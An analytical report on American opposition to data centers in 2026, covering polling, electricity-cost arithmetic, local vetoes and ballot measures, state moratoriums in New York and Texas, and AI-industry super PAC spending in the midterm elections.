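The purpose of a data center affects how people see it. ITIF and Public First asked whether the country should build more data centers for different uses. For online banking, video streaming and photo storage, 42 percent were in favor and 24 percent opposed. For training AI models, 31 percent were in favor and 33 percent opposed. Net support was lower for AI training than for the other uses by 26 points among people planning to vote Democratic and by 13 points among those planning to vote Republican, who still favored the AI data centers overall.

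This test is better than Change Research's, which only left out the mention of AI, because a respondent who hears "online banking" will not assume that the data center is for AI. The comparison may exaggerate the effect if respondents saw the uses side by side. Still, the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from a randomized experiment. People judged warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills each on its merits, but their judgments of data centers reflected their views of the AI industry.

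Annenberg's results are the main difficulty for the explanation that dislike of AI drives opposition to data centers. Heavy AI users were no less opposed than other people, and opposition jumped while views of AI stayed the same. But people can use a chatbot at work every day and still distrust the company that makes it. And the jump could have come from people who were already wary of AI and began to associate data centers with it. Annenberg interviewed most of the same people in both surveys, so it could check whether most of the new opponents had said in the spring that they expected harm from AI.

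Pew's data fit a general decline in opinion of data centers better than a reaction to any single problem. The share calling data centers mostly bad rose by at least 9 points on all five subjects, including tax revenue, which few opponents mention. People who come to dislike something often rate it lower on everything. On current evidence, attitudes toward AI and the industry behind it probably explain why data centers are less popular than warehouses, while water, power and noise give people a practical reason to fight a particular data center.

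### Whether data centers raise other people's bills

In Ansolabehere's survey, 66 percent of Americans expected a data center to raise electricity prices and 8 percent expected it to lower them. Much of a utility's cost is fixed, because poles, wires and substations cost about the same however much electricity flows through them. A data center can lower prices for other customers by sharing that fixed cost, or raise them by adding to it.

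Suppose a utility has fixed grid costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity, which is 10 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh). Each kWh must then recover 10 cents. A group of data centers adds 2 TWh of demand, and everyone pays the same rate:

| Added grid cost per year | Total cost ÷ total sales | Grid cost per kWh | Yearly cost for a home using 10,000 kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
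| $100 million | $1.1 billion ÷ 12 TWh | 9.2 cents | $917 |
| $200 million | $1.2 billion ÷ 12 TWh | 10 cents | $1,000 |
| $400 million | $1.4 billion ÷ 12 TWh | 11.7 cents | $1,167 |

The data centers lower other customers' bills if they add less than $200 million in costs and raise those bills if they add more. Regulators can instead charge data centers a separate rate. At 20 cents per kWh, the data centers would pay the whole $400 million and other customers would still pay 10 cents. Several companies have promised to pay for their upgrades in this way. Households fare worst if the utility spends the $400 million and the data centers never open. Unless a contract makes the developers pay, the other customers must then cover $1.4 billion over 10 TWh of sales, which raises their rate to 14 cents per kWh.

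A separate rate for the grid does not protect customers from higher prices for the power itself. In a wholesale market, extra demand can bring more expensive plants into use and raise the price for every buyer. If the 2 TWh raised that price by 1 cent per kWh, the other customers would pay $100 million more for their 10 TWh. Capacity markets, in which grid operators pay power plants to be available during peak demand, can pass on costs in the same way. When plants are scarce, the price rises for all capacity, not only the data centers' share.

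Plautz and Marshall reported in February that the evidence on whether data centers have raised electricity bills is mixed. Power prices had risen 6.7 percent in a year, but fuel prices and repairs to old equipment also affect bills, so the increase can't be attributed to data centers from that figure alone.

Virginia has more data centers than almost any other state, but decades of data center growth did not make energy there unusually expensive. HSToday's *Northern Virginia’s Data Center Alley Processes 70% of Global Internet Traffic* reports that the state's overall energy prices closely followed the national average from 2000 to 2023. Those prices cover more than electricity, however, and the period ends before most of the AI build-out. The article forecasts that data centers will push electricity costs up from now on.

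Grid spending gives critics stronger evidence. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an environmental advocacy group, identified 130 transmission projects approved in 2024 solely to connect private data centers, NationofChange reports. The projects were in seven states served by PJM, the grid operator for much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest. They show that data centers cause new costs, but whether other customers lose money depends on how much the data centers pay toward the grid.

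The Virginia record and the PJM projects can both be accurate. A grid with spare capacity can take on a large customer cheaply, as in the $100 million case, but a nearly full grid needs new lines and plants for each one. A Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory report cited by Ramakrishnan and Sanders found that data centers could use 11.8 percent of US electricity by 2030. Growth on that scale makes the expensive case more likely than in the past. ITIF's *Five concerns about AI data centers and what to do about them* argues that electricity use is a problem only if it raises household costs, makes the grid less reliable or harms the environment. The test is reasonable, but customers can apply it only if utilities disclose what each data center costs to serve and what it pays.

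### Water and jobs

Water is the most common word in opponents' answers, although data centers use a modest share of the country's supply. Fengqi You, an energy systems engineer at Cornell University, told Ramakrishnan and Sanders that the industry's water use was "nationally modest but potentially locally decisive". A large campus can strain a small town's water system even if it would make little difference to a big city's. National totals are therefore a poor answer to a resident's complaint, because the town needs to know how much water the cooling system will use on the hottest days and how much the town can spare.

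Jobs are the main reason people support data centers. In Gallup's survey, 55 percent of supporters mentioned employment. Construction brings many workers to an area, but they leave when the building is finished. Data & Society's *Myths of AI Data Centers Arent the Future of American Prosperity* (2026), a critical policy brief, argues that the economic benefits are largely short-term.

A finished data center needs few staff for its size. The AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers*, which is also critical of data centers, cites a report by the utility Indiana Michigan Power in which they created one-hundredth as many jobs as other industries for the same amount of power. Data centers inevitably do badly on that measure because they use so much electricity. The measure matters most where power is scarce and a data center could take the supply that a factory would need. Where power is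 plentiful, even a few permanent jobs are a gain, and property tax may be worth more to the town than the jobs, unless officials have already waived it to attract the project.

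## How local opposition stops or delays a data center

Early in 2026, the development firm Natelli Investments gave up its plan for a 250-megawatt data center in Wake County, North Carolina. The campus would have covered about 190 acres, with six buildings about 70 feet tall. Natelli had applied for rezoning and for annexation, which would have brought the land inside a municipality's boundary. Residents protested, signed petitions and spoke at public meetings about water, air quality and costs, according to *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026). Natelli withdrew both applications, but said it did so because changes to the zoning ordinance had delayed construction.

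A developer usually loses the least money if a project fails at the zoning stage. Before rezoning, it can hold land under an option, a contract that lets it buy later at an agreed price or walk away for a fee. Its other costs are mostly lawyers, engineers and studies. Once it has bought the land, borrowed money and ordered equipment, even a delay is expensive. The research firm BloombergNEF estimated that a state audit in Texas could delay 49.8 gigawatts of data centers and cost the projects up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). That is up to about $300 million per gigawatt, or $75 million for a project the size of Natelli's. Natelli probably lost much less, because a developer without zoning has little reason to order equipment.

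The table shows the main veto points after a developer has found a site, with a recent case for each.

| Veto point | Who can stop or delay the project | Case | What the developer stands to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annexation and rezoning | Town, city or county board | Natelli withdrew in Wake County | Option fees, studies and legal work |
| Referendum on rezoning | Local voters | Wilmington, Ohio, rejected four rezonings | The same, plus the cost of a campaign |
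| State environmental permit | State agency or governor | New York suspended permits | Time, and interest on land already bought |
| Grid connection | Utility, grid operator or utility commission | Texas ordered an audit | Time, while equipment loses value |
| Tax agreement | Local council, or voters in a referendum | Clarksville, Arkansas, voted on bonds | Tax savings, perhaps after construction has begun |
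| Lawsuit | Judge | A developer sued Saline Township, Michigan | Legal fees, and interest while the case runs |

Lawsuits can also work in the developer's favor. After Saline Township's board refused to rezone land for the OpenAI and Oracle project in 2025, the developer sued, and the township settled and allowed construction. A small township may not be able to afford a long case against a company with billions of dollars at stake. Residents can sue too, usually to overturn an approval. Miquel Vila, lead researcher at Data Center Watch, told Rogelberg that more of these fights might move to the courts.

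Political pressure can end a project without a formal refusal. In July 2026, the company Diode dropped a proposed data center near Cedar Creek Lake in Henderson County, Texas. It told county officials that the project did not meet Governor Greg Abbott's directives or the community's expectations, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *East Texas Data Center Withdraws After Falling Short Of Governor Abbott’s Standards* (2026). Abbott's office had an interest in taking credit, and its announcement does not show how much his directives mattered compared with local opposition.

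### The ballot measures of 2026

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers and favored limits in 40 of them. Ballotpedia, which tracks US elections, lists the results in *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026).

| Type of measure | Number | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida | Approved |
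| Partial ban, such as a ban on large data centers only | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine | Approved |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine | Approved |
| Zoning rules for land that had none | 2 | Adams County, Ohio | Approved |
| Voter approval for large projects | 2 | Grove City, Ohio; Janesville, Wisconsin | Approved |
| Financial guarantees from developers seeking tax incentives | 1 | Perry, Ohio | Approved |
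| Non-binding statement against data centers | 2 | Illinois | Approved |
| Non-binding statement in support | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio | Defeated |
| Rezoning from residential to industrial use | 4 | Wilmington, Ohio | Defeated |
| Permission for data centers on a particular site | 1 | Boulder City, Nevada | Defeated |
| Terms for negotiating with a data center company | 1 | Ashville, Ohio | Defeated |
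| Extra review of large developments | 1 | Harwood, North Dakota | Defeated |

Nine of the 41 measures were non-binding, and many of the binding ones stop short of a ban. Grove City's measure, for example, requires voter approval for any development that would cover over 50 acres, draw over 20 megawatts or need over 500,000 gallons of water daily. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) therefore overstates the results in saying that voters everywhere except Harwood either banned construction or halted all planned facilities.

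Harwood was the exception, though its vote was a poor test of support for data centers. Residents voted 325 to 105 against a rule that would have required an independent technical review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved a large project. The city council had already rezoned 320 acres for an Applied Digital data center in September 2025, and the rule would not have affected that project. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’*, described the result as a vote in favor of data centers. The mayor, who opposed the rule, disputes that the vote was a simple referendum on data centers, according to Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*.

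The industry won more clearly in Clarksville, Arkansas. On December 1, voters there upheld two ordinances that let the city issue up to $55 billion in bonds for a data center owned by the company Serverfarm, according to Platt (2026), in *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*. The ordinances also let the city lease the project to two companies and accept agreed payments from them instead of taxes. Residents had forced the referendum by collecting 425 signatures for each measure. Platt (2026) reported in July, in *Mixed opinions, limited information about $6.6 billion data center*, that opposition began only after developers had started clearing trees. By December the data center was under construction, and the vote was about its financing, not whether it could be built.

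Voters had decided six earlier measures in 2026, all against data centers. Counting Clarksville's two, they had favored limits in 46 of the year's 49 contests by December 5. *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) describes two more votes due that month. On December 8, Hollis, Maine, was to vote on a 180-day moratorium on data centers as small as 2,500 square feet. A week later, Mandan, North Dakota, was to decide whether to ban those that use 25 megawatts or more.

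These places are not a random sample of American towns. A measure reaches the ballot only if residents collect signatures or officials put it there, and people seldom do either without a local dispute. According to Mahoney, more than half of the November measures began as citizen initiatives. Ohio held 21 of the 41 contests, partly because its constitution lets city and village residents petition for a vote. Four of the Ohio contests were in Wilmington, where the same voters decided four measures that asked much the same question.

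However, the towns behind this lopsided record may not be unusually hostile to data centers. Mahoney reports that 77 percent of voters rejected data center development. Among people who took a side in national polls, 72 percent opposed a local data center in Gallup's spring survey and 81 percent did in Annenberg's summer survey. If about three-quarters of voters in most towns are opposed, data centers would lose almost every contest, wherever it was held. The comparison is rough because the measures differed so much, and people who vote in a midterm differ from the adults in a poll.

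### What the states paused

New York's moratorium, which Governor Kathy Hochul ordered on July 14, stops the state's Department of Environmental Conservation from issuing certain permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more. It exempts facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care, and it does not affect local permits. The department can still process applications that it had declared complete before the order, according to *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper. But starting construction does not exempt a developer, so a partly built data center that still needs one of these permits may have to wait.

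The pause lasts until another state agency finishes a study of how data centers affect energy, water, air and noise. Hochul said the study would take up to a year, but Foley's *New York just pressed pause on large data center permitting* (2026) points out that the order sets no deadline. The legislature had passed a broader bill in June, with a one-year moratorium on new permits for data centers above 20 megawatts, according to the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*.

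New York is also a small market, so the order affects the industry far less than a similar one in Virginia would. New York and New Jersey together had 657 megawatts of data centers operating at the end of 2025, about 6 percent of Virginia's 11,275. When Hochul signed the order, four very large data centers were operating in New York and 39 more had applications pending, according to Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale*.

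Texas attracts much more interest from developers. Governor Abbott's order of August 3 assigned an audit of data centers to the state's utility commission and its main grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT). Developers must disclose their tax breaks, owners, power and water needs, and plans to limit noise and other effects on neighbors. Those that do not comply cannot connect to the grid, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026).

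The audit covered only 250 to 300 of the more than 1,800 projects in ERCOT's queue. These were the first group, which ERCOT was already studying, and most were data centers. Cobler (2026) reports in *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals* that ERCOT had already planned to check them, and that Abbott's order moved the checks forward and added requirements. An audit that removed unrealistic proposals might help the remaining developers, because ERCOT would no longer have to plan power lines for data centers that nobody will build.

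The pause may have been more striking for its politics than its length. ERCOT said it would approve no large data center until after the November elections and expected to finish the audit in December (Inside Climate News, *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*). State environmental regulators were reviewing data center permits again by November 18 (Rains, 2026, *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*).

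Maine almost acted before either state. In April, its legislature passed a bill to ban data centers larger than 20 megawatts until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills supported a temporary moratorium but vetoed the bill because it did not exempt a project at a former paper mill in Jay, which she said had strong local support, according to her office's *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*. On April 29 the House voted 72 to 65 to override her, as Budion (2026) reports in *Despite initial support, Legislature fails to override Mills’ veto*. The override failed because it needed two-thirds, or 92 of the 137 votes cast. Three Maine communities then passed their own moratoriums in November.

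### What "blocked or delayed" measures

Data Center Watch publishes the most widely quoted measure of opposition. Its *Q1 2026* report (2026) counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March. For the second quarter, Data Center Watch counted 45 such projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

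Data Center Watch tracks local campaigns, petitions and government decisions, and adds up the estimated value of the projects they affect. It is a project of 10a Labs, a company that sells intelligence about AI, and describes its research as objective and nonpartisan. It also sells detailed reports on these disputes, so it benefits when opposition looks important, though customers who use the reports to choose sites have reason to want accurate figures.

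The free summaries combine blocked and delayed projects into one total, while the project-level data are for sale. A county could add $2 billion to that total by rejecting a $2 billion data center or by postponing a hearing on it for two months. Some headlines describe the whole total as blocked, as *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (Uko, 2026) did with the second-quarter figure.

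In a separate count of only canceled projects, Relae found that community opposition stopped 16 data centers in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier, according to *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026). Local governments formally denied seven and stopped four through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. Relae valued the 16 projects at $64 billion, an average of $4 billion, compared with an average of about $1.5 billion in Data Center Watch's second-quarter count. The two organizations may value projects differently, so this does not prove that opponents had begun to stop larger ones. Data Center Watch counted 45 projects blocked or delayed in the second quarter, and Relae's much lower count of cancellations in the third suggests that many of the projects in Data Center Watch's totals are only delayed.

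Data Center Watch also counts opposition groups. The number rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 across 49 states in March 2026, but then only to 843 in the second quarter. A dozen neighbors with a web page count the same as a large organization, so the total is better evidence of how widely opposition has spread than of how many people take part. Petition signatures can overstate local opposition. One petition against a Tennessee project drew more than 500,000 signatures in the second quarter, far more people than are likely to live near the site.

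#### Why the total is not comparable with capex

The $130 billion in the first quarter was close to the four largest spenders' combined capital spending for the same three months, about $133 billion. The similarity does not mean that opponents stopped as much investment as the industry made.

A project's value covers its whole construction, while the capex figure covers only three months. Suppose a developer plans to spend $2 billion on a data center over four years, at $125 million a quarter. If a county delays the start by one quarter, the total for delayed projects rises by $2 billion. The developer's spending that quarter falls by only $125 million, and the developer may still spend the full $2 billion later.

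The two figures also cover different companies and places. Many contested projects belong to developers outside the four companies, such as Natelli, who may not yet have a customer. The four companies' capex includes spending abroad and chips for existing buildings. Announced values are also estimates for projects that might never have gone ahead.

A better measure would be the spending that opposition prevented in each quarter. Calculating it would require knowing each project's construction schedule, how long opposition delayed the project, whether the developer built elsewhere, and whether the project would have been on time without the opposition.

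### Other causes of delay

Many data centers would be late even if nobody objected. In July, Patrizio (2026) reported in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* that as much as half of the capacity planned for the year could be delayed. In November, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), the International Energy Agency found that slow grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment were limiting the industry's growth. It also found that planned projects in Texas and Northern Virginia far exceeded what the grids there could support, and that developers would not build all of them.

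In August, ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, was considering requests to connect about 474 gigawatts of demand, about 90 percent of it from data centers. That was more than five times the highest demand its grid had ever met. Texas could not connect most of these projects within a few years even if nobody opposed them, so the cancellation of one is weak evidence that opposition stopped it.

Opposition and grid limits can also cause each other. A shortage of power may require a new transmission line or gas plant, which residents may also oppose. A developer delayed by a moratorium can lose its place in the supplier's schedule for transformers. Natelli cited zoning changes, which officials may have made because residents had been protesting. Data Center Watch would reasonably count this as opposition, while the developer could describe it as a regulatory delay.

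Researchers could better judge whether opposition stopped a project by checking whether it had its land, grid connection, financing and customer in place at the time. Opposition was almost certainly the cause if a project had all four and then lost a zoning vote, but one with only an option to buy land might have failed anyway. Data Center Watch reported that affected projects made up more than half of the large ones it began tracking in the second quarter. That share would be more informative if the firm followed every proposal from the start. If it tends to notice projects because of protests, the national share is lower.

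### Where blocked projects go

A developer with a customer and money to spend has good reason to try another site. Construction figures suggest that refusals had not reduced total construction by mid-2026. The real estate company CBRE found record data center construction in the first half of the year, the same period in which Data Center Watch's two totals add up to $198 billion. Demand for more space was strong, as only 1.4 percent of capacity in the main markets was vacant, according to Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*.

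Those figures cannot show the effect of refusals in 2026, because developers were mostly building on sites that officials had approved earlier. The refusals may not reduce construction until 2027 or later. Atlanta overtook Northern Virginia in the amount under construction, which shows that the industry can shift between regions. Opposition could explain that shift, but so could cheaper land or a faster grid connection. CBRE did find, however, that local approvals had become a constraint alongside power.

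Moving a project elsewhere also becomes harder as more places restrict data centers before receiving a proposal. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium in June after Google proposed a $2 billion data center in neighboring Hermantown, Minnesota. Independence County, Arkansas, has banned new data centers through 2031 because of its limited water supply, although it had no specific proposal. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) lists several such cases. If these restrictions spread, a company blocked in one county may be unable to build in neighboring ones either. Vila says hearings become more heated as developers move into rural areas, where residents have little experience with large data centers.

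Some developers avoid the grid instead of moving to another state. An article for the American College of Environmental Lawyers argues that stricter grid rules in Texas have encouraged data centers to use off-grid power. Nearly half of the gas plant capacity proposed in the state would supply data centers directly. But a gas plant on the site adds a source of pollution for the neighbors.

A successful campaign keeps a data center out of a town. It affects the industry less if the developer quickly finds another site, and more if moving adds years of delay or requires more expensive power. Losing a site also affects Amazon or Microsoft much less than a developer with only one, because they have dozens of projects and can send the chips to another building.

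## What AI did in the 2026 elections

By mid-2026, AI was unpopular with American voters but ranked low among their concerns. In March, 57 percent told NBC News that its risks outweighed its benefits. When the progressive firm Blue Rose Research asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues, AI came 29th in importance, although it had risen more than any other issue (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*).

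The ranking probably understates how much the issue mattered in November. It dates from before the summer, when opposition to data centers grew quickly, and it covers AI rather than data centers. A voter angry about her electricity bill might have named the cost of living as her main concern, even if she blamed a data center for the bill.

Campaigns acted as if the issue mattered. By early September, they and outside groups had spent more than $45 million on ads that mentioned data centers, according to MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026). In late October, Politico counted 579 such ads in battleground races, almost all hostile to data centers. Democrats ran nearly 80 percent of them.

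### Would a candidate's position change votes?

Politico's October poll asked how a candidate's position on a local data center would affect people's support. Forty-seven percent said they would be more likely to support a Democrat who opposed one, and 36 percent said the same of a Republican. Forty-one percent said they would be less likely to support a Republican who favored one, and 39 percent said the same of a Democrat. In January, candidates who favored construction would have gained slightly in support.

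Answers like these overstate how many votes an issue moves. Someone who already planned to vote for a candidate can still answer "more likely." The question also draws attention to one issue, which voters weigh against party, prices and everything else. And many voters don't know the candidates' positions. In the same poll, 46 percent did not know where their own House candidate stood on data centers.

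Many voters can tell a pollster that they dislike a candidate's position while few change their votes because of it. For example, if 41 of 100 voters say they are less likely to support a Republican who favors a nearby data center, 30 of them might have been planning to vote for the Democrat anyway. If the other 11 are as well informed as Politico's respondents, about 6 of them know the candidate's position. If one of those 6 cares enough to abandon the Republican, the candidate loses one vote in 100, which could still decide a close race. The 30 and the one in 6 are invented for illustration.

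A better survey would ask people to choose between two imaginary candidates whose positions on several issues vary at random. Researchers could then measure how much a position on data centers matters when voters have other issues to consider.

### Two networks with opposite aims

Two networks of super PACs spent most of the AI money. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025 with about $100 million, supports light regulation and a single national law that overrides state AI laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, each gave it $25 million (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its largest donors.

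Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, started a few months later to oppose it. Its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to the network, on the condition that none of the money goes to elections. Both networks have separate arms for supporting Democrats and Republicans.

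Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that the networks want to send a signal to other politicians as well as elect candidates. Leading the Future warns that it will attack politicians who push for AI rules without consulting the industry, while Public First promises to support them. A network can therefore lose a race and still influence how lawmakers behave, though its threat is weaker if its targets keep winning.

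### What the totals and win rates conceal

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Tech Influence Watch, a tracker by the writer Molly White. Many reports give a figure of $250 million, which includes $170 million spent by cryptocurrency groups (White 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). Those groups had their own aims, and they spent $64 million opposing the Democrat Sherrod Brown in Ohio's Senate race, almost as much as all the AI groups spent nationwide.

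A super PAC can raise its win rate by giving small sums to candidates who are almost certain to win. Fairshake, the largest crypto network, claimed victory in 86 of 93 races, or 92 percent. By White's slightly different count, it won all 74 races where its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its money went to candidates who lost. Spending on safe seats may still earn a lawmaker's goodwill, but winning them is not evidence that the donor can swing an election.

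The AI networks also avoided close contests in the fall. By October 29, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, Sledge found. They had spent $50.7 million on primaries. The table shows AI money in the competitive races listed in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). Some of this money paid for primary campaigns, but the table gives the November results. Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group, and Guardrails Alliance campaigns for stronger regulation.

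| Race | AI group | Candidate it helped | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future | Darline Graham (R) | $4.1 million | Lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | Mike Rogers (R) | Just over $1 million | Lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First | Rhett Marques (R) | $960,000 | Lost |
| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | Susan Collins (R) | $810,000 | Lost |
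| North Carolina, 1st District | Guardrails Alliance | Don Davis (D) | $612,000 | Won |
| Colorado, 8th District | Public First | Manny Rutinel (D) | $600,000 | Won |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future | Laurie Buckhout (R) | $509,000 | Lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First | Pete Ricketts (R) | $263,000 | Won |
| Iowa, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | Ashley Hinson (R) | $171,000 | Lost |
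| Kansas, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | Roger Marshall (R) | $81,000 | Lost |

Seven of the eight Republicans lost and both Democrats won. Democrats won almost everywhere that year, so this record mostly reflects which party each group backed. It is poor evidence that AI money hurts a candidate or that voters preferred one network's policies to the other's.

### New York's 12th District

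The most expensive fight between the networks was the June Democratic primary in Manhattan to replace Representative Jerry Nadler. One candidate, state assemblyman Alex Bores, had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Rogelberg puts the total at $27 million, including spending by other groups that favor AI safety, while Sledge counts $21.3 million from the two networks alone.

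Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who took 39 percent of the vote. Lasher told both AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." He was already the favorite, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg had contributed $10 million to support him.

The result was not a defeat for AI regulation. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. Voters who wanted strict rules could choose either man, so the vote does not measure how much they cared about the issue.

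It is also unclear whether the attacks on Bores hurt him. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for the advocacy group Encode AI, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. But Public First was spending nearly twice as much to promote him, and its ads could have produced the same rise. Calvin's group supports AI safety laws, so he has reason to credit the backlash. At least $15 million in support was not enough for Bores to beat a well-funded favorite with similar views.

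### South Carolina's Senate race

In South Carolina, the candidates disagreed about data centers. The Republican incumbent, Darline Graham, supported them, and her Democratic opponent, the pediatrician Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million to help Graham, according to Stan, or $4.1 million by White's count. The AI industry spent more on this race than on any other competitive general election race.

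Andrews's supporters attacked Graham over the super PAC money. The attack website *Data Center Darline* (2026) quoted her as saying "We have to have data centers" and linked the quote to tax breaks, electricity bills and the super PAC's donors in Silicon Valley. It also described how Spartanburg residents had gone to court over a data center project worth nearly $3 billion.

Democrat Annie Andrews won the US Senate race in South Carolina, ending decades of Republican dominance, according to The Sumter Item's *Democrat Annie Andrews wins US Senate election in South Carolina* (2026). Raw Story's *Stunning upset in deep red South Carolina* (2026) reported that she led by roughly 51 to 47 percent with about 86 percent of the expected vote counted.

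The race shows that a Democrat can campaign against data centers in a conservative state and win, and that industry money can give an opponent something to attack. It is much harder to say whether opposing data centers won Andrews the race. Democrats also took Republican Senate seats in Texas, Iowa and Kansas, so she may have won largely because of the national mood. One check would be whether she ran further ahead of other Democrats on the ballot in precincts near the Spartanburg site than elsewhere in the state.

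### The claim that data centers helped Democrats

By November 6, Democrats had won 54 Senate seats and 259 House seats, their biggest congressional landslide in half a century, according to *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (Aronoff, 2026). The researchers who run the UMass Poll argued in Talking Points Memo that Republicans' ties to an unpopular AI industry "may have contributed" to their defeat. The article's headline makes the stronger claim that the AI backlash helped Democrats win.

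Their argument holds only if voters dislike data centers, associate them with Republicans, and care enough to vote differently or stay home. Polls support the first two conditions. The UMass Poll found that even the strongest supporters of Trump's MAGA movement opposed a local data center, by 42 to 25 percent. Nearly half of Americans told Politico that Republicans were the party most eager to build data centers, up from 38 percent in January. The evidence that voters care enough to vote differently or stay home is much weaker. The local ballot measures don't provide it, because a person could vote to ban data centers and for a Republican senator on the same day.

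The result has other good explanations. The president's party usually loses seats in a midterm, prices were high, and the war in Iran had affected gas prices. Garofalo (2026), in *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results*, accepts that all of these predicted a Democratic victory, but adds that few people expected one so large. But an unexpectedly large victory does not point to data centers in particular, because voters could have been angrier about prices or the war than forecasters realized.

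These explanations also overlap. Amy Kremer, who chairs the conservative AI safety group Humans First, lists data centers alongside tariffs and gas prices as things that cost people money. If a voter turned against Republicans because her electricity bill had risen, and she blamed a data center for the increase, "prices" and "data centers" would both be correct explanations.

Individual races can support either side. Aronoff points to New Jersey's 2nd District, where Democrats won unexpectedly. But *Most battleground House races have data centers on the way* (Allen and Baustin, 2026) reported that in June more than 200 data centers were going up in dozens of competitive House districts. Democrats were bound to win many of those districts in a landslide.

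Some candidates who opposed data center construction lost. Mike Rogers, the Republican candidate for Senate in Michigan, endorsed a pause on it in August and lost. In North Carolina's primaries, two congressional candidates backed by AI companies defeated louder critics of local data centers, Heatmap reports. In Utah, Representative Blake Moore survived a primary challenger who had attacked his position on a huge data center project. Other factors also affected each result, so these cases don't settle whether opposing data centers helps candidates win.

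### A model from Ontario

Political scientists have measured this kind of backlash before. In *Electoral Backlash against Climate Policy* (2016), Leah Stokes studied whether voters in rural Ontario punished the province's Liberal government for wind turbines near their homes. A 2009 law had taken decisions about turbine sites away from municipalities, so residents could not vote a project down locally and knew which government to blame.

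Stokes compared how the Liberal vote changed between elections in precincts with turbines and in precincts without them. This removes the effect of lasting differences between places, such as one town always having been more conservative than another. But developers might have chosen places where the Liberals were already losing support, so Stokes also used wind strength, which affects where developers build but has no obvious effect on votes except through the turbines. If the Liberals lost more support in windier precincts, turbines were the likely reason.

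She estimated that the governing party lost between 4 and 10 percent of the vote because of the turbines, and that the effect extended about 3 kilometers. Voters did not punish the federal Liberal party, which was not responsible for the law. This makes the result more convincing, because a general turn against Liberals would have hurt both parties.

The method measures only the extra loss near turbines. If the dispute had also turned people against the government in Toronto, that loss would have affected both sides of the comparison and cancelled out. The study also covers one policy in mostly rural areas of one province, where a single party was clearly responsible.

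A study of data centers would compare precincts within a few kilometers of a proposed site with similar precincts farther away, and check that votes in the two groups had shifted similarly in earlier elections. It would be difficult to find a substitute for wind strength, because developers look for power lines and cheap land, and places with both may differ politically in other ways. A study could instead use sites that developers seriously considered but dropped before residents heard about them.

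Responsibility for data centers is less clear in the United States, where local boards and governors of both parties approve them. A good study would therefore also check whether Democratic officials who had approved data centers lost votes near the sites. If they did, the backlash would be against whoever approved the projects, and Democrats would have gained from it mainly because Republicans held national power.

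### County and neighborhood evidence from 2026

The most detailed analysis of the election results comes from Humans First, which examined 1,540 counties in 16 states. Fox News' *Red counties with data center projects swung away from GOP in midterms* (2026) reports that counties with large data centers moved 2.2 percentage points further toward Democrats than their states' other counties. Humans First found such a gap in 14 of the 16 states and in 25 of the 27 races for governor and Senate that it studied.

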